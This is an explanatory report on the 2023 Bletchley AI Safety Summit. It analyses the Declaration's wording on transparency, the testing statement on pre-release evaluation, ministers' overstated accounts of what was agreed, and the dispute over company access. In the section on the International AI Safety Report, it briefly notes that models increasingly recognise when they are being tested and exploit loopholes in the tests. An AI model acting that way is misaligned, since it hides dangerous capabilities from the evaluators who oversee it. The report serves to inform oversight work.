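# The Bletchley Declaration and the 2023 agreement on testing frontier AI models before release

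## What was the Bletchley Park summit, and which documents came out of it?

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The British government, then under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the site north of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed the Bletchley Declaration (the Declaration), in which they described the risks of the most capable AI systems and resolved to cooperate on them. On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten named companies backed a plan for testing new models before and after release. The UK published the plan as a chair's statement (the testing statement).

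### Frontier AI and its evaluation

Both texts concern frontier AI. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the term covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was an obvious example at the time. The definition is relative and sets no threshold for computing power or test scores, so someone has to judge which models meet it.

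An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. For example, the AI Safety Institute, the testing body that Britain launched at the summit, has described "human uplift" evaluations. In these, researchers assess how much further a malicious person could get with a harmful task by using an AI system than by using existing tools such as internet search.

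Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a British government team, noted in its first progress report that the non-profit ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation". This is roughly a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help.

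External evaluation is done by someone other than the developer. In 2026, for example, the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, tested the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyber-attack simulations from start to finish.

External evaluation and pre-deployment testing overlap, but either can happen without the other. A company can test its own model before launch with no outside check on the result, while an institute that first gets access on launch day can evaluate the model thoroughly but too late to affect the launch. British ministers wanted evaluation that was both external and early, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives their reasons. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them,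 and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require very sensitive national security knowledge, which only governments hold.

### From June to October 2023

Sunak's government announced the summit in early June 2023, on the day he met President Biden at the White House. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to agree safety measures "to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". On 12 June, Sunak (2023) told an audience of technology companies in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

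His speech left the terms of access open and gave no dates or list of models. "Early" access might mean access before release, but "priority" access need only mean better access than other users get. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

The government already had a team that could use this access. It announced the team in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of public money, according to Computer Weekly. In June, ministers appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, who was to report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The taskforce was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth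 to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

In the Frontier AI Taskforce progress report of 7 September, Hogarth wrote that the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years of experience, when he arrived. He said that eleven weeks after his arrival, his team had more than 50 years of experience between them, but he gave no headcount. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the evaluations, because "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". He also wrote that the three companies had committed to "deep model access", a stronger phrase than the one Sunak had used in June.

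On the day of the report, the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. The team's purpose had also shifted. The science and technology department said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the original £100 million was for an expert team to help the country adopt "the next generation of safe AI", and that the new name recognised the team's role in evaluating risk.

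Preparations for the summit ran alongside. A release of 24 August, which Bletchley Park (2023) carried on its own site, confirmed a November date, and on 4 September the UK government published five objectives:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
2. a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take
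4. areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of model capabilities and new standards
5. a demonstration of how safe development would allow AI to do good around the world

The summit's objectives did not include government testing before release. The fourth came closest, but it treated evaluation as a subject for research collaboration. Sunak went further in a speech on 26 October, which TRT World quoted as the summit opened. He said his "ultimate goal" was an international approach in which partners ensure that AI systems are "safe before they are released". He also confirmed that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute.

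The next day the leading developers published their safety policies, which Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan had requested in September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas that she wanted the companies to address, including evaluation, security of model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could run), vulnerability reporting, information sharing with governments, and controls on training data.

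The most demanding item was "responsible capability scaling". A company that adopted it would state in advance which risks it monitors, whom it notifies when it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. People in the field now usually call such a published policy a safety framework.

Seven companies took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's press release that day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, gives the number as six and omits Inflection, but both the page that collects the policies and the later record of the summit include it. Officials published their own paper of suggested practices at the same time, noting that it did not represent policy "that must be enacted". They also released a survey of nine countries, in which the share of respondents who agreed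 that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore.

### The two days

About 150 people attended, including ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives. Critics complained about the guest list.

The programme for 1 November, which the government had published two weeks earlier as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), consisted mainly of eight roundtables. They were open in the sense that all the groups of guests sat together. In the first four, participants discussed dangers:

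- misuse of frontier models, for example in biological or cyber attacks
- unpredictable leaps in capability as developers scale their models up
- loss of human control over very advanced systems
- harms from the spread of AI through society, such as election disruption and bias

The other four covered remedies, with one each on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The countries agreed the Declaration the same day.

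On 2 November, Sunak convened a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met her foreign counterparts to settle next steps. The Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, also led a roundtable on priorities for international attention up to 2028, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

This arrangement partly explains why the two main texts have different parties. All the governments listed in the Declaration, including China's, took part on the first day. The testing statement came out of a session on the second day, which included far fewer governments and not China's. Companies also took part in that session.

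The participants also agreed to meet again. South Korea was to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France was to host a full in-person summit a year later.

### The four documents

The UK government published the testing statement as *Safety Testing* (2023) and released two other documents the same day. *"State of the Science" Report* (2023) is a statement on a planned scientific report, and *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is the government's own account of the whole event.

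| Document | Date | Author | Parties | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Declaration | 1 November 2023 | The attending governments, jointly | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | The risks of frontier AI and an agenda for cooperation |
| The testing statement | 2 November 2023 | The UK, as chair | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | Testing of new models before and after release, and the part of governments in it |
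| "State of the Science" statement | 2 November 2023 | The UK, as chair | 29 countries and the EU | An international scientific report on frontier AI |
| The Chair's Summary | 2 November 2023 | The UK, as chair | None; it is the UK's own account | The whole summit, with proposals for later meetings |

The ten companies in the testing statement include Google and its AI division, Google DeepMind, as separate names. The 29th country in the "State of the Science" statement is Mexico, which is missing from the Declaration's list. Neither document contains an explanation.

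The scientific report was the most concrete follow-up that all the countries accepted. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it, with a panel of representatives from the participating countries to advise him. The UK government asked Bengio's group to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, without making policy recommendations, and to publish before the next summit.

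Of the four documents, the Declaration carries the most weight because it is the only one the governments adopted as their own. In the other three, the UK, as chair, reports what participants accepted or discussed. The Chair's Summary carries the least weight because it mixes points of agreement with ideas that only some participants raised. The summary says that some participants suggested governments should test models early in training as well as before release, and that others wanted a model to be presumed dangerous until its developer proves it safe. The participants adopted neither idea and left both for future sessions.

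Ministers then gave accounts of the summit that people have often quoted in place of the documents. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. In a UK government press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he borrowed Hogarth's image and said that nobody should rely on companies "to mark their own homework". A week later, the science and technology department told MPs about a "joint agreement" that frontier models should undergo safety tests before and after their introduction (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). These accounts are good evidence of what the British government thought it had secured, but the other governments and the companies did not write them.

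### The British and American institutes

Britain launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit to continue the work of the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its initial functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, conduct research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its first milestone, according to the testing statement, was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

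In the paper that introduced AISI to Parliament, the UK government wrote that AISI was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe", and would not be responsible for release decisions. Information sharing was also to be voluntary. If AISI found a dangerous capability in a model, it could tell the developer and ministers, but it had no power of its own to stop the model's release.

AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note to its *Fourth progress report*, and kept the same abbreviation.

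Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. TRT World quoted her office as saying the institute would create "guidelines, tools, benchmarks, and best practices" for identifying and reducing AI risk. In the summit's closing press release, Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". The Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

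## What does the Declaration say about transparency and evaluation?

In the Declaration, 28 governments and the EU encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. They did not specify who should receive this information or when, and they did not ask for test results. They held developers responsible for testing their models but did not mention testing by governments or before release.

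### Frontier AI and "catastrophic" harm

The UK government's text of the Declaration defines frontier AI by comparison with the capabilities "present in today's most advanced models". The governments also included some narrow systems, which would presumably include one built only to design biological molecules.

The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, every model as capable as GPT-4 permanently counts as frontier AI, including many that are now cheap and ordinary. If it refers to the day someone applies the definition, only the leading models at that time count.

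The governments thought harm from these models could come mainly from people misusing them on purpose or from developers failing to keep them in line with human intent. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the models amplifying risks such as disinformation. They wrote that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The technology news site Silicon UK went further than the Declaration, reporting that the countries had agreed that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The words "to humanity" are not in the Declaration, and the governments gave no probability or date for a catastrophe. According to the UK government's summaries of the first day's roundtables, participants in the session on loss of control thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence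 to rule one out for future models.

The governments cautiously concluded from their finding that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks "and of actions to address them". Read literally, this wording applies the urgency to understanding possible actions rather than taking them.

### The paragraph on developers

In the Declaration, the governments affirm that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", which they should meet through "systems for safety testing, through evaluations, and by other appropriate measures".

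The Declaration places this responsibility on "actors", so it would apply to a state laboratory as much as to a company. Safety "must be considered across the AI lifecycle", which includes the time before release, but the sentence doesn't specify who should run the tests, at what stage, or what should happen if a model does badly. A company that tested its own model a month after launch and kept the findings private could still claim to have acted on it.

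The second sentence is the one about transparency. The governments encourage "all relevant actors" to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about "their plans" for measuring, monitoring and mitigating capabilities that could do harm. Almost every phrase leaves room:

- "Encourage" is a request, and a developer can decline it.
- "All relevant actors" is wider than "developers", but nobody in particular has to respond.
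- "Context-appropriate" leaves someone to judge how much openness a situation calls for, and in practice this is the developer.
- "Their plans" limits the subject to what a developer intends to do.

A company might think its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could do what the sentence encourages by publishing a policy to test for this ability (measure), watch how customers use the model (monitor) and block dangerous requests (mitigate). It would not have to publish the test results, describe the model or tell anyone if a customer got past the block.

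"Accountability" could be read more strictly, as requiring developers to share results, because a developer can hardly answer for its plans unless someone can check whether it carried them out. But the governments named no body to which developers would answer and set no deadline or format, so either a blog post or a confidential letter to a ministry would be enough.

### The agenda for governments

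Later in the text, the governments set a two-part agenda on frontier risk. The first part is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific, evidence-based understanding of them as capabilities increase.

In the second part, on policy, the governments would build "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each country would write its own. These would include "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing", and public-sector capability and research, "alongside increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities".

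"Increased transparency" is broader than the request to developers because it is not limited to plans and could include results and incidents. However, the governments set no baseline for measuring an increase and did not say whether they would require it or only hope for it. Testers also need metrics and tools, but a government could help develop these without ever examining a model. The public-sector capability in the list comes closest to providing a basis for bodies like AISI, but the Declaration does not give such bodies access to anything.

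The whole second part of the agenda is also qualified. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate", while recognising that their approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". A country with a strict disclosure law and one with none could therefore both say they were following it.

The verbs show a similar pattern. The table sorts the four that matter most by who is supposed to act.

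| Verb | Who is to act | What they are to do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | The governments | Work together on AI risks, support a research network and keep up a global dialogue |
| Affirm | Developers, in one case; otherwise nobody in particular | Ensure the safety of frontier systems, including through testing; the other uses state general principles |
| Encourage | "All relevant actors" | Be transparent and accountable about their plans |
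| Recognise | The governments | Consider a proportionate, "pro-innovation" approach and accept that national policies may differ |

"Resolve" is the strongest of the four verbs, because the governments use it to commit themselves. They use it four times, about cooperation, research or dialogue, but never about testing a model or disclosing anything. "Encourage" occurs once, in the sentence on transparency.

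### What British officials had already written down

British officials had a much more specific version to hand. Five days before the Declaration, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government listed what a developer could tell the authorities at each stage of a model's life:

- Before training, it could describe the model and its data, the computing power it planned to use, the dangerous capabilities it expected, and the evidence from smaller models that the training run was safe enough.
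- During training, it could share evaluation results from each checkpoint, including any dangerous capability that had emerged and whether this was a surprise.
- At release, it could share the results of internal and external evaluations, with details of the time spent on them and the testers' independence and access, and the model's capabilities with and without safeguards.

The officials also suggested that developers report incidents and near-misses, including those involving systems not yet in use. A report could give the dates, the models involved, the harm done and how the developer could have avoided it.

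Under the proposal, governments could get the full information, while rival companies, outside evaluators and customers would get the parts they needed. The public could get a summary, such as a model card (a short document that describes a model and its limits). In the most serious cases, a developer would notify the authorities when a model reached a risk threshold, and again before deployment, after adding safeguards and reassessing the risk.

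The officials considered it particularly important for external evaluators to have access to models before deployment. They wanted evaluators to have enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose), and versions without safety measures, to see what a user might get out of it after breaking the safeguards.

The officials called the paper a "potential menu", left companies to decide which items applied to them, and admitted that the right authorities to receive the information might not exist yet. The items were not British policy, so the paper is not evidence that Britain sought these terms at the summit and failed to get them. But it does show that the Declaration could have been more specific if the governments had wanted it to be.

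The paper also contains the best defence of the phrase "context-appropriate". A developer that published its methods for drawing out a dangerous capability could help the people it was worried about. Officials dealt with this by varying the level of detail by recipient. The Declaration uses the general phrase but includes no such scheme.

### What the vague wording bought and what it cost

The Declaration does not name a recipient for developers' information, and the main gain from this was broad agreement. In its press release of 1 November, the UK Government (2023) described a "world-first agreement" among leading AI nations, "including the United States and China". Those two countries lead the development of frontier models and compete with each other over it. Naming a recipient would have required deciding whether American companies should report to a body with Chinese members, and Chinese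 companies to a body with American members.

The Declaration's loose wording plausibly helped it win wide agreement, but this is an inference, because the text does not record who asked for which phrase. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times in a short text, usually where it lets a government or a company avoid a firm commitment. In return, both powers accepted in writing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that its developers bear a special responsibility for safety.

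More recent diplomacy also suggests that firm terms would have been hard to get. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Shortly before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology.

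People at the summit were already asking for more than the governments had agreed. According to the UK government's roundtable summaries, participants in the session on developers said that company safety policies needed to improve within "months, not years", and that such policies were only a baseline and did not remove the need for regulation. Participants in the session for scientists wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies that sell AI. A session chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences concluded that the promise of benefits did not justify skipping or rushing safety testing. These discussions did not commit any government, but they show that the demand for stricter terms did not come only from the West.

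AI100, a research project on AI's effects on society, published its first overall report in five years on 10 November 2026. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress* (2026), the project found that the declarations from AI summits and conferences have neither legal force nor normative effect, and that the discussion had moved from safety to economic gain.

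The first charge is right about the Declaration, which is a political commitment that no court can enforce. Its effect on norms is harder to judge. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, which is roughly what the governments had encouraged. However, leading developers had published safety policies at Britain's request before the Declaration, and companies made a more explicit promise at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the Declaration probably deserves little of the credit.

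A smaller group of governments has since agreed on more specific wording. In a text announced in Paris on 9 November 2026, developers committed to disclosing known risks, and non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement still contained no timetable or sanctions.

### From the "State of the Science" to the International AI Safety Report

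The Declaration led to one concrete product that all the attending countries supported, Bengio's scientific report. In the chair's statement *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the UK presented the report as part of the Declaration's commitment to a shared understanding of risk, which is in the first half of the agenda. The governments commissioned nothing comparable for the second half, which includes transparency and testing tools.

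An interim version came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio's team published two shorter updates that autumn. On 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, it published the second full edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed. AISI houses part of the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They made no policy recommendations, as the 2023 statement required.

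Governments give technical feedback through an advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) and the UN each nominated a member, according to Bengio and colleagues. The list includes China and every other country in the original Declaration except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The broad agreement of 2023 had therefore lost its most important member, even for a report that imposes no obligations.

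The scope has also narrowed. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues focused on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they quoted the Declaration's sentence on frontier risk to explain this focus. They left the broader concerns to others, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That panel has 40 members, according to the think tank Brookings, and Bengio is one of its two chairs. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

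Researchers use Bengio's report to decide what to study next, which is one of the purposes the 2023 statement gave for it. For instance, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a list agreed by researchers from universities, companies and governments, bases its proposals partly on the report.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found that reliable pre-deployment testing had become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Bengio told Transformer in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several such concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

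Test results were also inconclusive. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The report cannot make up for what the Declaration left out on transparency, because its writers summarise existing research and their mandate gives them no right to see a company's unpublished results. Developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed drafts, but they chose what to share. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

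## What did governments and companies agree about testing models before release?

In the testing statement, ten countries, the EU and ten companies agreed that frontier models should undergo outside evaluation before and after release, and that governments have a growing role in ensuring this. No company promised in the statement to hand over a model or to delay a launch until testers had finished. British ministers and officials soon gave stronger accounts of what had been agreed at the session, and a dispute followed about what the companies had promised.

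### The parties

The statement came out of a session on the afternoon of 2 November. The UK government lists these participants:

- Governments: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union
- Companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI

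A footnote defines "governments" and "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers, so references to governments also cover the EU.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented Sunak in the preparations, explained the guest list to MPs on 8 November. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the governments were the G7 (seven large advanced economies) and other "like-minded partners". The British side invited the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, as well as Mistral, a young French company that favours open models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford counted nine developers, while the statement lists ten, presumably because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one.

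Eight of the ten names belong to American companies. Mistral is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Nationality matters because the participants divided the work among governments by where developers build their models.

### The statement, clause by clause

In the opening sentence, the participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. They later acknowledge, note, welcome and highlight other points, but the text never uses the words "agree" or "commit".

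The core of the statement is five acknowledgements. In the first, the participants call it "critical" that developers build frontier AI safely and that the risks of new models are rigorously assessed before and after deployment, but they do not say who should assess them.

The second acknowledgement is that developers have the responsibility "to devise and conduct safety testing" and the technical means to fix the problems found. Each developer therefore still tests its own model, in addition to the outside evaluation. Businesses that deploy the models and people who use them share responsibility for safe use.

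Most of the later argument depends on the third acknowledgement, in which governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" for frontier models "developed within their countries". A government could fill this role without testing models itself, by asking a non-profit or a commercial laboratory to test them or by checking that the developer had hired one. The participants gave no starting point or target for the "increasing" role, and they tied it to "locally applicable legal frameworks", so a government that had no testing law would have to rely on persuasion.

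The phrase "developed within their countries" puts the country where a model's developer is based in charge of external evaluation. On this reading, the United States leads on eight of the ten companies, France on Mistral, and the United Kingdom on at most one, Google DeepMind. The participants gave no rule for a model that teams in two countries build together.

Other governments can take part only "as appropriate", and only if they have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". AISI fits that description well. But under this clause it would test an American model as the US government's partner, and Britain would have no right of its own to test it. British ministers rarely mentioned this limit when they presented the institute as the place where the world's new models would be tested.

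The participants wrote that the tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". This is the statement's firmest sentence on testing before release, but it sets no minimum period, so a weekend of tests before a Monday launch would satisfy it. The statement also does nothing to relieve the commercial pressure to release early, which Clifford told MPs was likely to make the length of testing a problem. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4, largely internally, when it had no serious competitor in chatbots. He expected the pressure to be very large for OpenAI's next model, because every extra month of testing would delay its release to customers.

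The third acknowledgement ends with a reservation for deploying states, meaning countries where people use a model, whoever developed it. The home state's role is "without prejudice" to these governments' responsibilities and powers to protect their citizens against critical risks. In legal usage, the phrase means that existing rights are unaffected. The Japanese or Italian government, for example, may still decide for itself whether a model is safe enough for its public, even if the home state claims its own tests have settled the matter for everyone. The phrase gives deploying states no new power, and they have no right to see the model early.

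In the fourth acknowledgement, governments plan to invest in their own capacity to test models, "depending on their circumstances". In the fifth, they "will plan to" share the results of these evaluations with other countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

There are good reasons for the last condition. A full report on how testers got a model to help with a pathogen, or on a flaw in its safeguards that the developer has not yet repaired, could do harm if misused. But whoever holds the results, usually the home state, also decides whether the condition is met. "Outcomes" could mean a detailed technical report or a single sentence. The clause covers only the external evaluations, not a developer's own test results.

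The recipients under the clause are countries where the model "will be deployed", including those that did not take part in the session, and the future tense suggests that they should be told before the launch. Britain and the United States partly put the idea into practice in April 2024, when they announced a partnership that included sharing "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models, according to the UK Government. Both already had testing institutes, and the partnership did not help other countries where the models would be deployed.

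Governments also planned to work on best practice, exchange staff, and develop common testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards. Participants would look to help developing countries acquire testing skills.

In the statement, no company commits to giving testers a model, warning a government that a launch is coming, waiting for a result or changing anything if the result is bad. The statement does not use the word "access". Access is implied, since nobody can examine an unreleased model without it, but the participants left open how testers would get it, on what terms and from which company. These are the points on which a developer and a government are most likely to disagree.

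### An American model in Canada and Kenya

Suppose an American company plans to launch a chatbot built on a new frontier model in the United States, Canada and Kenya on 1 June. The United States and Canada are parties to the testing statement. Kenya agreed to the Declaration the day before that statement was made, but took no part in the session on testing.

The company tests the model first, because testing is its responsibility. The US government, as the home state, should then ensure that someone outside the company also tests it before 1 June. It can use its own institute or rely on a private evaluator, and it can bring in Canadian experts if it thinks their interests and skills fit. Canada and Kenya cannot insist on joining. They can ask the company directly for early access, but it can refuse. From 1 June they can examine the chatbot as any customer could, but by then the public is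 using it, and they see only the version with safeguards.

Whether a government gets to test a model can depend more on the company's choice than on whether the country is a party to the testing statement. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that got access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Canada did not get access, although it had been a party to the statement for more than two years by then.

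Suppose that on 20 May the American testers find that the model can plan an attack on a hospital's computer network with very little human help. Under the sharing clause, the US government would plan to tell the countries where the model is about to launch, including Canada and Kenya. It might send Canada the full report, because American and Canadian intelligence services have worked together for decades, and give Kenya only a summary or nothing. Kenya would have no grounds for complaint, because the government that shares the findings decides what is safe and appropriate to share.

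Under the statement, only the company can delay the launch. It could go ahead on 1 June even after receiving the testers' finding. The US government could stop it only by using a power under American law or by persuading the company. Canada and Kenya could use whatever powers they have at home to restrict the chatbot, and the company might then postpone its launch there, but this would not delay the release in the United States.

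Even this local power would have little effect if the company published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Canadians and Kenyans could get the model from abroad on the day of its release, and nobody could recall it.

### What British ministers and officials reported

The British government published several accounts of the session in the following week, and most of them describe a firmer agreement than the testing statement does. On 9 November, Donelan made an oral statement to the House of Commons, which Hansard, the official record of debates, published as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Paul Scully, a junior minister in her department, issued the written statement the same day. The table compares both of these, along with three earlier accounts, with the testing statement.

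| Account | What it reports | Where it goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 2 November (UK government) | Countries and companies "agree a plan" with "a role for governments in testing" | Governments in the statement have a role in seeing that testing happens, which others may carry out |
| Speech, 2 November (Sunak) | A "landmark agreement" to test new models together before release; companies will "deepen the privileged access that the UK has" | The statement has nothing about access, for Britain or anyone else |
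| Chair's Summary, 2 November (UK government) | Participants "agreed to state-led testing"; companies "would support" independent testing of their next models | States do not lead the testing in the statement, and companies do not undertake to support it |
| Written statement, 9 November (UK Parliament) | "A joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested" before and after roll-out | "Should" has become a settled arrangement, credited to the summit's attendees in general |
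| Oral statement, 9 November (Hansard) | "An agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" | Governments lead, and the developers' own role in testing has disappeared |

The press release follows the statement most closely. Further down, it says in almost the same words that governments have a role in "seeing that external safety testing" occurs. Sunak was also accurate when he said, in the same speech as his remark on access, that the partnership rested on "a series of principles" about shared responsibilities. Both documents show that the participants had settled on principles, but their quotable lines suggest that the participants agreed to more.

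"State-led" and "Government-led" are the largest changes from the statement, in which developers devise and conduct tests and governments see that outsiders do some as well. Ministers may have had AISI in mind, since Britain did intend to run tests itself. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the new body would test frontier models "before and after they are released", including open-source ones. But this was a British plan, and the nine other countries had not adopted it for themselves. In the same release, the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's foundation.

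In the Chair's Summary, the UK government reported that the companies had agreed to support "the next iteration of their models" undergoing "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". This is the nearest thing to a written promise by the companies. The wording covers only one generation of models, and a company could satisfy it with a private evaluator of its own choosing.

According to a second sentence, which is more specific about Britain, the UK "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to work with AISI to allow pre-deployment testing. The sentence does not name the companies or quote their commitments, and the British government published no separate text of the commitments alongside the summary.

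Journalists tended to report the strongest version of the agreement. Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) opened with a deal to "vet" models before release, a word that suggests the power to reject one. The same report called the agreement non-binding and quoted Sunak as saying that binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually. UK AISI's *First AI Safety Summit* later gave a fair and far more modest summary of the document, saying that leaders and companies agreed on the significance of the risks and "the importance of testing".

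### Did the companies promise access?

The difference between the texts led to a public dispute in April 2024, when Politico reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet given AISI any unreleased model. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the companies had failed to keep a commitment, and took this as a sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests.

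The newsletter also reported the companies' objections. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". People at other laboratories worried about leaked trade secrets and delayed releases. A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to comply with American rules. Meta's position looks like backsliding from what Sunak had announced. It is a defensible reading of the home-state clause in the testing statement, although that clause also provides for governments to work together on evaluations.

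Many in Parliament assumed that developers had promised access to their models. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, told the Commons a week after the summit that it was good to have "access to the frontier models that the summit agreed". The following spring he said that developers had agreed to "submit new models" to AISI, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

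*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists among the summit's results an agreement by nine developers "to work with Governments, including national security actors," on pre-deployment testing. The footnote cites the testing statement for these words, but the statement does not contain them. They come from Clifford's evidence to the committee. The mistake made the promise look better documented than it was. Later in the report, the MPs wrote more carefully that a refusal of access would contravene the "reported agreement".

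Clifford's account is nevertheless the best evidence that the companies promised access. He had helped prepare the summit, and he spoke less than a week after it. When an MP asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access to their models, he replied that they "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing" for extreme national security risks. He said all nine had signed up.

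Other evidence also suggests that the companies agreed to let testers see models before release. Sunak announced their agreement on access in a speech at the summit itself. Their executives almost certainly knew about the speech, and the companies' published comments did not contradict him. Three of the companies had offered Britain some form of early access in June. The companies also joined a plan to collaborate on tests before release, which would seem to make little sense if the testers could never see an unreleased model.

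The first argument against an agreement on access is that the statement from the second day does not contain the promise Clifford told MPs they would find there. He also said that the detailed access agreements were still under negotiation, and only with the three companies that had made the offer in June. He described them as "very complex documents", full of commercial and security sensitivities. If the terms were still open on 8 November, the companies can at most have agreed on 2 November to keep negotiating them.

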